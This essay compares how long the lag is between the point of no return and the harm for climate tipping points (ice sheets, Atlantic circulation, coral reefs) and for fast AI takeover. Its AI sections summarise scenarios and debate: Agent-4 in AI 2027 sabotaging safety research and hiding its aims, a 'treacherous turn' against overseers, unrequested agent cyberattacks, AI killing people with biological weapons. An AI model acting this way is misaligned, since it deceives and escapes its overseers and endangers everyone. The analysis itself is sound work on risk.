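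Glaciologists who believe parts of West Antarctica have crossed a threshold don't generally conclude that the outcome is beyond human control. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), Ricarda Winkelmann stresses that crossing a tipping point "doesn't mean immediate collapse" and that the loss unfolds over centuries. The researchers who made the four-metre estimate think immediate emission cuts could still prevent that outcome. Stokes and colleagues are closer to Hansen, since they expect several metres of rise over the coming centuries unless the world becomes cooler than it is now. They suggest a safe limit of about 1 °C of warming or less.

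The difference is partly about whose harm counts. In the runs by van den Akker and colleagues, the rapid collapse starts after everyone now alive has died. This collapse fits Hansen's definition only if the consequences for young people include harm to their descendants.

### What the lag is worth

Global sea level was rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year in 2023. According to Stokes and colleagues, the IPCC suggests that rates of 10 to 20 millimetres a year would make it hard to carry out adaptation measures with long lead times. That range is a rough guide to when difficulties are likely, not a measured limit. The collapse of Thwaites and Pine Island would add 3 millimetres a year, bringing the 2023 rate to about 7.5, which is still below the range. But sea-level rise is accelerating, and if that continues, the rate could pass 10 millimetres a year as early as 2100, long before the rapid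 collapse begins in any of the runs.

Large coastal defences take decades to build. London's Thames Barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the North Sea flood that prompted it. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years from decision to completion and can cope with a sea one metre higher than on the day of the decision. Suppose also that the sea rises a total of four metres at a steady rate.

| | Four metres over ten centuries | Four metres over two centuries |
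|---|---|---|
| Rate of rise | 4 mm a year | 20 mm a year |
| Rise during the 30 years of planning and building | 12 cm | 60 cm |
| Useful life after completion | 220 years | 20 years |
| Latest start on a replacement | Year 220 | Year 20 |

If the rise is spread over ten centuries, the sea rises slightly more slowly than it does today, and each barrier serves several generations. If it is spread over two centuries, the city has to start the second barrier ten years before it finishes the first, so it has to pay for both at once and choose the height of the second before it has any experience with the first. The urgency ratio for the first barrier is 30/250, or 0.12, in the slow case and 30/50, or 0.6, in the fast one. Both are below 1, but in the fast case a delay of 20 years would leave no spare time.

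Assuming a steady rate of ice loss is also too optimistic. In the main model run by van den Akker and colleagues, the ice sheet lost ice slowly for several centuries, then much faster for two centuries. A city that planned its defences from the first 400 years would be badly prepared for the faster loss that followed.

Even a slow rise in sea level eventually floods low-lying land, and about 230 million people live within a metre of sea level. Belize moved its capital inland long ago, but its largest city would flood after one metre of rise, according to Durham University's *1.5°C target too high for polar ice sheets and sea level rise*. Global Tipping Points (2023) notes that beyond some height, raising sea walls becomes impractical and people have to consider moving. A long lag before flooding lets a city move gradually, by ending construction in the lowest districts and using the existing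 buildings there until they wear out. If the lag is short, people have to abandon homes and infrastructure that they could otherwise have used for decades.

People won't necessarily use extra time well. Global Tipping Points notes that slow change creates little sense of urgency, and that planners may not know for a very long time what level the sea will finally reach. A town might build a wall if it expects one metre of sea-level rise, but might do better to start moving if it expects four.

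Emission cuts can still slow the rise, even if they can't prevent it. In one model that includes collapsing ice cliffs, Antarctica adds about 1.5 millimetres a year to sea level in 2100 if warming stops at 1.5 °C, nearly 5 at 3 °C, and more than 15 with very high emissions. Stokes and colleagues also cite an estimate that every five-year delay in peaking carbon dioxide emissions adds about 20 centimetres to sea level in 2300. In the example above, that would shorten a barrier's useful life by 50 years in the slow case and 10 years in the fast one.

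## The Atlantic overturning circulation and coral reefs

Ice sheets are among the slowest parts of the climate system, so they are a poor guide to how fast other parts can tip. Warm-water coral reefs and the winter mixing of surface and deep water south of Greenland can each collapse in about ten years. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which depends partly on that mixing, probably takes 50 to 100 years to shut down. In recent model projections, the mixing stops decades before the circulation does, so the circulation could be committed to a shutdown while it still carries a lot of heat.

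### The salt feedback

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. Around Greenland and Iceland, the water loses heat to the winter air, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation moves up to a million billion watts of heat northward, about 50 times as much power as humanity uses, and helps keep north-western Europe mild.

Salt makes water denser, which helps it sink. In the regions where the water sinks, more rain and snow fall than evaporate, so the surface would grow fresher if currents did not bring salt from the subtropics. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, so the surface water becomes less dense and less of it sinks, which weakens the circulation further.

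In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model that this feedback can give the ocean two stable states. In a stripped-down version, q is the strength of the circulation, as a fraction of its strength if north and south were equally salty. The freshness of the northern water, s, reduces it:

q = 1 − s

Rain and meltwater freshen the north at a rate f, and the circulation flushes the freshness away at a rate q × s. The two balance when

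f = q(1 − q)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/4, when q is 1/2. If f is 0.16, the circulation settles at 0.8 of full strength. A strength of 0.2 also balances, but it is unstable. If f is 0.24, the circulation settles at 0.6. If f is 0.26, no strength gives a balance, so fresh water builds up until the sinking stops. In this model, a circulation that has lost only 40 per cent of its strength is already close to a shutdown. Lowering f back to 0.24 doesn't restart it, because there is no longer a northward current to bring in salt.

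Larger models behave in much the same way. Kopp and colleagues report that the circulation collapses when modellers add more than about 0.1 to 0.5 million cubic metres of fresh water per second to the North Atlantic. To restart it, they have to cut the freshwater flow well below the level that caused the collapse.

*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) describes another feedback, which works within the sinking regions. Winter mixing brings up slightly warmer water from below, which loses heat to the air, becomes denser and keeps the mixing going. If the mixing fails, rain collects in a light layer at the surface and makes mixing harder the next winter. This feedback involves only a few seas, so it can act much faster than one that depends on salt from the subtropics.

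### Decades or centuries

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a collapse of the circulation would take about 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. The range is wide partly because the speed depends on the size of the disturbance. During the last ice age, icebergs repeatedly released large amounts of fresh water into the North Atlantic, and seabed records show no sign of a lag before the circulation slowed or collapsed. Kopp and colleagues listed the circulation as potentially Gladwellian partly because of this evidence. In models, a massive injection of fresh water can also stop the circulation in less than 30 years.

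In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) use a model in which the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) reaches its tipping point at about 65 times the present rate of melting from Greenland. They think the real circulation is probably closer to its threshold. According to Drijfhout and colleagues, the shutdown takes 50 to 100 years under realistic warming.

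Estimates of how long a collapse takes also depend on which event marks its start. In the runs by van Westen and colleagues that end in collapse, the sinking that feeds the deep current falls almost to zero about 100 years before the current nearly disappears. Someone who measured only the final drop would report a much faster collapse.

Researchers also use the word "abrupt" differently, which causes confusion. Drijfhout and colleagues do not call a change abrupt if it takes 50 to 100 years. In *The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP)*, Winkelmann, Dennis and colleagues also use the word for any change that is faster than is typical for the system, and this circulation typically changes over centuries to millennia.

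### Shutdown after 2100

Most climate projections stop at 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues examined ten models with runs that continue to 2300 or 2500. The deep northern circulation shut down in all nine of the extended high-emission runs. Its flow was between 14 and 26 million cubic metres per second in the late twentieth century and fell to between 1 and 6 million. With low emissions, the circulation shut down in two of nine extended runs. Anyone who stopped these runs in 2100 would have seen a weakened circulation and might have concluded that it would survive.

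The deep mixing failed much earlier, around the middle of this century in the high-emission runs. On average, it declined about 30 years before the circulation did. Warming seems to start the process, because the sea loses less heat to warmer winter air and mixes less deeply. The circulation then weakens and brings less salt, and this salt feedback becomes the main cause of further decline. This is a clear example of commitment preceding realization by decades.

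In one model, the circulation declined in almost the same way under high and low emissions. Drijfhout and colleagues suggest that it may have passed its tipping point before 2050, when the pressure in the low-emission scenario begins to fall, or even around the start of this century. If so, the point of no return for emission cuts of that size came several generations before the shutdown. In another model, the circulation stabilized at a weaker level, but only under low emissions.

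In every extended run where the flow dropped below about 10 million cubic metres per second by 2100, the circulation later shut down. If the models without extended runs behave the same way, the circulation shuts down in 70 per cent of all the models under high emissions, 37 per cent under intermediate emissions and 25 per cent under low emissions. Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the slightly lower figures in the paper's closing paragraph. These shares of models would equal the real odds of a shutdown only if the models were a fair sample of how the ocean might behave.

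There is reason to doubt the models. They leave out the growing meltwater from Greenland, and many have salinity errors that make the circulation too stable. They may also be too sensitive to changes in air pollution, which would exaggerate the circulation's decline. Drijfhout and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors lead the models to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

"Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes", a 2025 study in *Nature* by Baker and colleagues, is compatible with these results, though it might seem to contradict them. Drijfhout and colleagues agree that some overturning continues, but in their runs it is a shallow, wind-driven loop that releases little heat in the north. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) complained that the Baker study's title and the press releases about it sent confusing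 messages. Rahmstorf is one of Drijfhout's co-authors, so his view is not neutral.

If the circulation collapsed, the ocean north of 45 degrees, roughly the latitude of Bordeaux, would release less than a fifth as much heat to the air as it does now. North-western Europe would cool strongly unless greenhouse warming outweighed the loss. Tropical rain belts would shift, and Kopp and colleagues cite estimates that a collapse could raise sea level along North America's Atlantic coast by up to half a metre. Some of this harm would arrive while the circulation was still weakening, so people would not have the full 50 to 100 years to prepare.

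They might not recognize the start of the decline either. Instruments have monitored the circulation at 26 degrees north only since 2004, and the measured weakening is barely distinguishable from natural variation, if at all. Winter mixing has become shallower over the past five to ten years in all the deep-mixing regions that Drijfhout and colleagues checked, which matches the models but could also be chance. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), Rahmstorf argues that fast emission cuts would greatly reduce the risk of a shutdown but can no longer eliminate it.

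### The same emissions, different outcomes

The usual estimate of the circulation's threshold is 4 °C of warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C. The lower end is close to today's level, and the upper end is above most projections for this century. Some model results suggest that the circulation may have no single threshold temperature, though more research might narrow the range.

For *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022) ran a NASA climate model ten times with the same mid-range emissions and slightly different starting conditions. After 400 years, the circulation was stable in eight runs and had collapsed in the other two, even though the researchers had not added any fresh water to cause a collapse. Orbe, Rind and colleagues report in *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation* that the runs began to diverge after 2090, when the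 growth of carbon dioxide slowed. Chance differences in how sea ice drifted and melted in the Irminger Sea, south-east of Greenland, reduced evaporation and left the surface fresher in some runs than in others.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, think such results undermine the idea of a threshold for this circulation. If a threshold exists at some level of warming, identical emissions should always lead to the same side of it, even though scientists may not know where it is. When they don't, part of the uncertainty comes from chance, and better measurements of the threshold can't remove it.

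Under a milder interpretation, which Drijfhout and colleagues mention, the circulation may have a threshold, and random disturbances may tip it when it comes close. That seems plausible, since the ice streams in Greenland also made the date of collapse unpredictable in simulations. But even then, nobody could say that the circulation was safe at 2 °C and certain to collapse at 2.1 °C. Scientists could at most estimate a probability of collapse for each emissions path, and ten runs give only a rough estimate. Two collapses in ten are compatible with a true chance of about 3 to 56 per cent in that model.

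The speed of warming may matter as well as its level. In simulations, Van Westen and colleagues raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different speeds. When it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, over 1,750 years, the circulation was still stable at 5.5 °C. Over the past decade, atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen by an average of 2.6 parts per million a year, close to the slower of the two rates that led to collapse.

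Fast warming makes the surface water lighter before the deep ocean can adjust, so the surface water no longer sinks far enough. With slow warming, the surface and the interior become lighter together, and sea ice retreats, exposing new areas where water can lose heat and sink. The circulation fails because the change is too fast, as with the herbivores that starve when their food supply improves too quickly.

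These results come from one model, and van Westen and colleagues added a constant flow of fresh water because the model's circulation was too stable. With a smaller flow, the circulation recovered under a mid-range emissions path that made it collapse with the larger flow. We can therefore infer little about the real ocean from the 2 °C figure. The contrast between the fast and slow runs is more informative, because all three runs had the same added flow. It suggests that the risks of reaching 2 °C could be quite different depending on how quickly the world warms.

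### Elements that tip within a decade

The subpolar gyre is a loop of currents south of Greenland that includes the Labrador and Irminger Seas. Deep mixing can stop there even if the wider overturning circulation survives. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that the threshold for this is about 1.8 °C of warming and that the shutdown takes about ten years. Many climate models show a collapse by 2050, followed by rapid cooling over the northern Atlantic and changes in European temperatures and tropical rainfall.

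In the runs by Drijfhout and colleagues, the loss of deep mixing in these seas was also an early stage in the decline of the overturning circulation. The same event could therefore be a realized change for the gyre and the start of a much slower change for the whole Atlantic. The Nordic Seas further north seem more resilient, and in some runs mixing continued there and the overturning survived.

Coral reefs are the other fast tipping element. Corals depend on algae that live in their tissue, and they expel the algae when the water gets too hot. This is called bleaching, and corals starve if it lasts too long. A badly damaged reef needs a decade or more to recover, so reefs decline when marine heatwaves return sooner than that.

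The 2025 Global Tipping Points report, by 160 scientists, concludes that reefs are already crossing their threshold, with warming at 1.4 °C. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the threshold at 1.2 °C, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. Timothy Lenton, who led the report, was "almost certain" that reefs had crossed it, according to Al-Monitor's *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit* (2025). The evidence includes the temperature estimates and unprecedented coral deaths across the tropics.

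Not everyone accepted this conclusion. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project mentions a controversy over what counts as a tipping point. Reefs are hard to classify because they are thousands of separate ecosystems, each of which may fail at a different temperature. Their combined decline could be steep even without a global feedback driving it. Some corals may also adapt to heat, which would let more reefs survive than the estimated threshold implies.

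The headline's "point of no return" also overstates the report. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), a partner in the work, says that extensive reefs will be lost unless global warming is reversed, and that small refuges may survive. Reefs have probably passed their threshold, but people can still affect how much is left. Global Tipping Points recommends reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution to help reefs withstand heat, and eventually returning towards 1 °C of warming. However, cooling the planet takes many decades, while reefs can die within a decade.

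The overshoot rule leads to the same conclusion, because it allows fast elements only short overshoots. Ritchie and colleagues found that reefs and the subpolar gyre were the most likely to tip during an overshoot.

Reefs and the Greenland ice sheet have similar thresholds, but their timescales differ by a factor of about a thousand, so a low threshold does not imply a fast collapse. The thresholds and timescales below are estimates from Armstrong McKay and colleagues, except the reef threshold, which is from McField and colleagues. The lags are rough judgements based on the studies described so far.

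| Element | Threshold (range) | Time to tip (range) | Lag between commitment and most of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | About 10 years | Years at most |
| Subpolar gyre mixing | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) | Years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) | Decades to a century |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Centuries to millennia |
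| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Millennia |

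## Fast AI takeover scenarios

Coral reefs, among the fastest climate tipping elements, take about ten years to collapse. Some AI researchers think an AI system could go from useful to uncontrollable in a few months, and that it might then kill nearly everyone. They disagree about the length of the lag between the loss of control and the deaths. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed scenario, puts it at about two and a half years. The lag could be shorter if AI systems can attack as soon as they escape control, or last decades if they still need people to run power plants, mines and chip factories. A longer lag would help only if people could regain control during it, which they can't do in most of these scenarios.

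### Why the lag might be very short

The argument for a short lag starts with AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build better systems, which then do the same work faster. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. More generally, suppose the first step takes a time T and each later step takes r times as long as the previous one. Nobody knows what r would be, but if it is below 1, the total never exceeds T/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy improvements, the total grows without limit and there is no intelligence explosion.

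Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the feedback with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In their scenario, the leading company's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 that June and 50 that September.

These numbers overstate the speed of AI progress as a whole, because better algorithms account for only about half of it. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5 times faster. Diminishing returns also set in sooner. If human researchers would have used up the available improvements in 5 to 10 years, then with a multiplier of 100, they would run out in 18 to 37 days. An explosion of this kind would soon level off, though perhaps far above human ability.

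Speed also makes oversight harder. In September 2027 of the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed. If a committee takes four weeks to decide what to do about them, each copy can do nearly four years of human work in that time. Checking falls behind even earlier in the scenario, when people need several days to double-check what the previous model does in one. If they need three days, ten days of the model's work takes 30 days to check.

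A takeover may also come without warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with hostile aims would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, and to turn on them only when it was strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because safe and dangerous systems would both behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn from their mistakes, because nobody would survive the first serious one.

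If all of this is right, an AI could become dangerous within months, look safe throughout, and attack only when it expected to succeed. The point of no return and the catastrophe might then be days apart. The argument is probably weakest on concealment, because a system would have to hide its aims from when it first had them until it could win, including any period when it was not yet good at hiding them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 fails to do this.

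### The "speed limit" comparison

In autumn 2026, AI began to compete with climate change for public attention. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) introduces both as frightening and human-caused. Some people said at the time that physics limits how fast the climate can change but not how fast AI can develop.

Both ice loss and AI progress have speed limits. Even extreme warming would probably need thousands of years to melt Greenland's ice. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4's enormous workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because the copies have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Chips and power stations also take time to build. The limits on AI allow much faster change than those on an ice sheet, and nobody knows exactly where they are.

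A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

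In that case, the harm would begin almost as soon as people lost control, because a botnet can do damage from the moment it exists. The harm would still fall far short of extinction, and people could try to rebuild their networks, though the swarm might resist.

Governments may need longer than 12 months to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law took 24 months to pass and put into effect, the urgency ratio would be between 24/12 = 2 and 24/6 = 4. Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and thinks even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Two extra years would lower the ratio to between 0.67 and 0.8, so the same law would take effect in time.

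Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has already promised to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach a global agreement, which is likely to be the hardest step. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

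### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three other writers published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, a "slowdown" in which people stay in control and a "race" in which they lose control.

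The scenario's dates are uncertain. When it came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the transition from automated research engineers to AI that outperforms people at everything could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than they depicted.

| Date in the scenario | What happens in the race ending | Place in the timeline |
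|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company | People could know |
| October 2027 | The findings leak, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Commitment |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 finishes a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals; China offers major concessions for a pause, and the United States refuses | |
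| December 2027 | Humans have their last plausible chance of controlling their future | Point of no return |
| 2028 | Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the military, and new factories reach a million robots a month | |
| Late 2029 | People realize that they are obsolete and that AI could overpower them | Everyone knows |
| Mid-2030 | AI releases biological weapons, and almost everyone dies | Realization |

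The lag between the vote and the deaths is about 32 months. For the first two months, people can still change the outcome. Even in December, they could probably switch Agent-5 off if they tried. In the remaining 30 months, they have no plausible way to regain control. As with an ice sheet, the point of no return comes after commitment, but here most of the lag comes after the point of no return.

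People have about three months between the first evidence and the point of no return. That is enough time to carry out the safety team's proposal to stop using Agent-4 and bring back its predecessor. Officials had already agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. If a shutdown took two weeks, the urgency ratio would be only about 0.15. Unlike the *Titanic*'s crew, OpenBrain's committee has time to avoid the danger, but it isn't sure the danger is real.

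When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety-research tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them. Monitoring tools also indicate that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tools are prone to false alarms. Each finding might have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee accepts quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear.

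The 30-month lag that follows has two causes. The AI systems need time to build robots and factories, and they gain by waiting because their chances of success improve as they gather power. An ice sheet's lag depends on physics, but the AI systems choose part of this one, so an attempt to regain control during this time might prompt them to attack earlier.

The public also becomes more trusting with each week that passes without an attack, and the people who predicted disaster are ridiculed. Diseases are cured and poverty disappears. When the attack comes, the biological weapons spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Most victims die within hours, so they learn of the danger only shortly before it kills them.

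Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts this last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that biological extinction is far from certain, because a world with such advanced weapons would also have advanced defences. He also wants individuals to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them.

In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might discover how in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 might sabotage their work. Both arguments seem sound on their own assumptions. The point of no return could come later or not at all if loyal AI systems were already widespread by the end of 2027, but better technology doesn't help the defenders much if nobody can build such systems.

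Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* had described a similar lag five years earlier. In its first example, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people intend). Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could stop theirs. Kokotajlo writes that "it's already game over", even though the first AI to escape might then need years to conquer the world.

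That conclusion holds only if the other developers can't be persuaded or stopped. The later scenario is less pessimistic, since China asks for a pause while humans still have some control. If a rival can change its mind, the point of no return may come later than in Kokotajlo's example.

### How long AI would need people

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". At present, AI depends on many people to mine ores, run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would stop running once the power failed.

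In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might stop depending on people. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. These systems would have to run the whole supply chain, from digging up quartz to etching chips.

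Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply force precisely, and a human body can work for decades with little maintenance. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't much use, even with good software.

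Lee also expects production to take time. Six years ago, he visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Once someone has a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap and reliable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

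A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If companies make 10,000 humanoids a year and double their output annually, they reach about 10 million a year after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. This assumes that demand does not weaken and that the robots are capable enough to be relevant.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily AI could replace knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even if all the machines and textbooks remained. Thousands of workers know unwritten details, such as which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

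Lee thinks machines may do 99 per cent of many jobs and still need a person for the rest, such as someone at a particular mine in Chile to do what the robot can't. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such cases eventually, but also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent system might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades to develop.

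Their disagreement changes the lag by decades. Suppose people lose control of AI at the end of 2027 and the AI then waits until it can survive alone. If that becomes possible ten years from now, the lag is about nine years. If it takes 50 years, the lag is almost half a century, which is comparable to the time the Atlantic overturning circulation would take to collapse. These figures are rough, because an AI that already controlled governments and companies might automate the supply chain much faster than ordinary businesses would.

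Lee's estimate is also hard to reconcile with some warnings from AI companies. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. If extinction requires self-sufficient AI, as Cotra suggests, and the chance of developing it within 20 years is below 10 per cent, as Lee estimates, then Hubinger's figure is too high.

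The two views are compatible if AI doesn't need to survive the attack. A system could misjudge its own abilities, or pursue a goal that didn't require it to survive. It could also do terrible damage without killing everyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reports Amodei's suggestion that hostile AI could build robots and take over infrastructure and devices already connected to computer networks.

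AI could also depend on people without obeying them. Lee thinks that if people were willing to go along, AI could run a whole society by directing them through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Axios also describes a less extreme possibility, raised by Dean Ball of OpenAI, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. These agents would be outside human control but would still rely on human businesses.

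People have some leverage while AI depends on their work, because they could refuse to do it. The more workers the AI needs, the more leverage they have. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. It would be hard to coerce that many workers, and a large strike could do real damage. If the number fell to a few thousand, threats or high pay might be enough to secure their help. Cotra would like researchers to map the supply chain and track the number over time. It could serve as a rough measure of people's remaining ability to act.

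In the race ending, people never use this leverage. Many workers take jobs in the robot factories because the pay is excellent and nobody has shown them a reason to refuse. The AI's physical dependence on people delays extinction, but it delays the point of no return only if people recognize the danger before that dependence ends.

### How fast robots could build robots

The lag in *AI 2027* is short because its robot economy grows very quickly. The modern human economy takes about 20 years to double, though a few countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggest that a fully robotic economy with enough raw materials might also double in under a year. They think much shorter doubling times may eventually be possible, since some plants and insects multiply in weeks and bacteria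 in hours.

A robot economy that started at one per cent the size of the human economy would need between six and seven doublings to catch up. How long this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Comparison | Time to grow from 1 per cent to the size of the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Modern human economy | About 130 years |
| 1 year | Car factory producing its own weight | Between 6 and 7 years |
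| 4 weeks | Fast-breeding insects | About 6 months |

A car factory is a doubtful guide to how fast robots could double the economy, because it makes cars rather than more car factories. It also relies on parts from other factories and materials mined by other companies. Robots would have to double the mines, power stations and chip plants too, some of which take years to build. Insects can copy themselves completely, but nobody knows how to make a machine that can.

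The scenario avoids part of this problem by converting existing factories, as the United States did during the Second World War. Its robot makers reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which is about 1,200 times an output of 10,000 a year, or roughly ten doublings. If output doubled once a year, the increase would take a decade. In the scenario it takes well under two years because Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent systems design the robots and manage their construction, money is abundant, and governments waive most regulations. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot economy probably takes much longer to grow, and people live longer after losing control.

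### How the forecasts have moved

The expected date of a takeover has moved in both directions since 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they felt more confident in the new dates because they had found better ways to estimate them. One was to measure how much AI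 was speeding up programmers' work and extrapolate.

The largest change came in November, with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with AI this capable would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, every forecaster in the group thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially.

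The main evidence was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. The intelligence-explosion argument depends on this feedback, in which AI speeds up AI progress, so the estimate is more relevant than another high test score.

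It is also a single estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be a little over 1.2, about the same as in the scenario's early 2026, when a multiplier of 1.5 on the algorithmic half of progress gives an overall speed-up of 1.25. The real world would then be several months behind the scenario instead of ahead of it.

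If the November forecast is right, the time left to prepare has shrunk by far more than the three months that have passed since August. A government that started a two-year programme in August, expecting it to finish around the time superhuman AI researchers arrived, might now expect to finish a year after they arrive. Climate scientists also revise their estimates of thresholds, but they rarely have to change such a near deadline by so much.

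METR's estimate is about the speed of AI research, not the supply of robots or chip factories. Faster research may bring forward the date when people could lose control of AI, but bring forward the date when AI could do without people by less. The lag between the two dates would then be longer, but people would have less time to prevent the loss of control.

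## AI agents that resist being stopped

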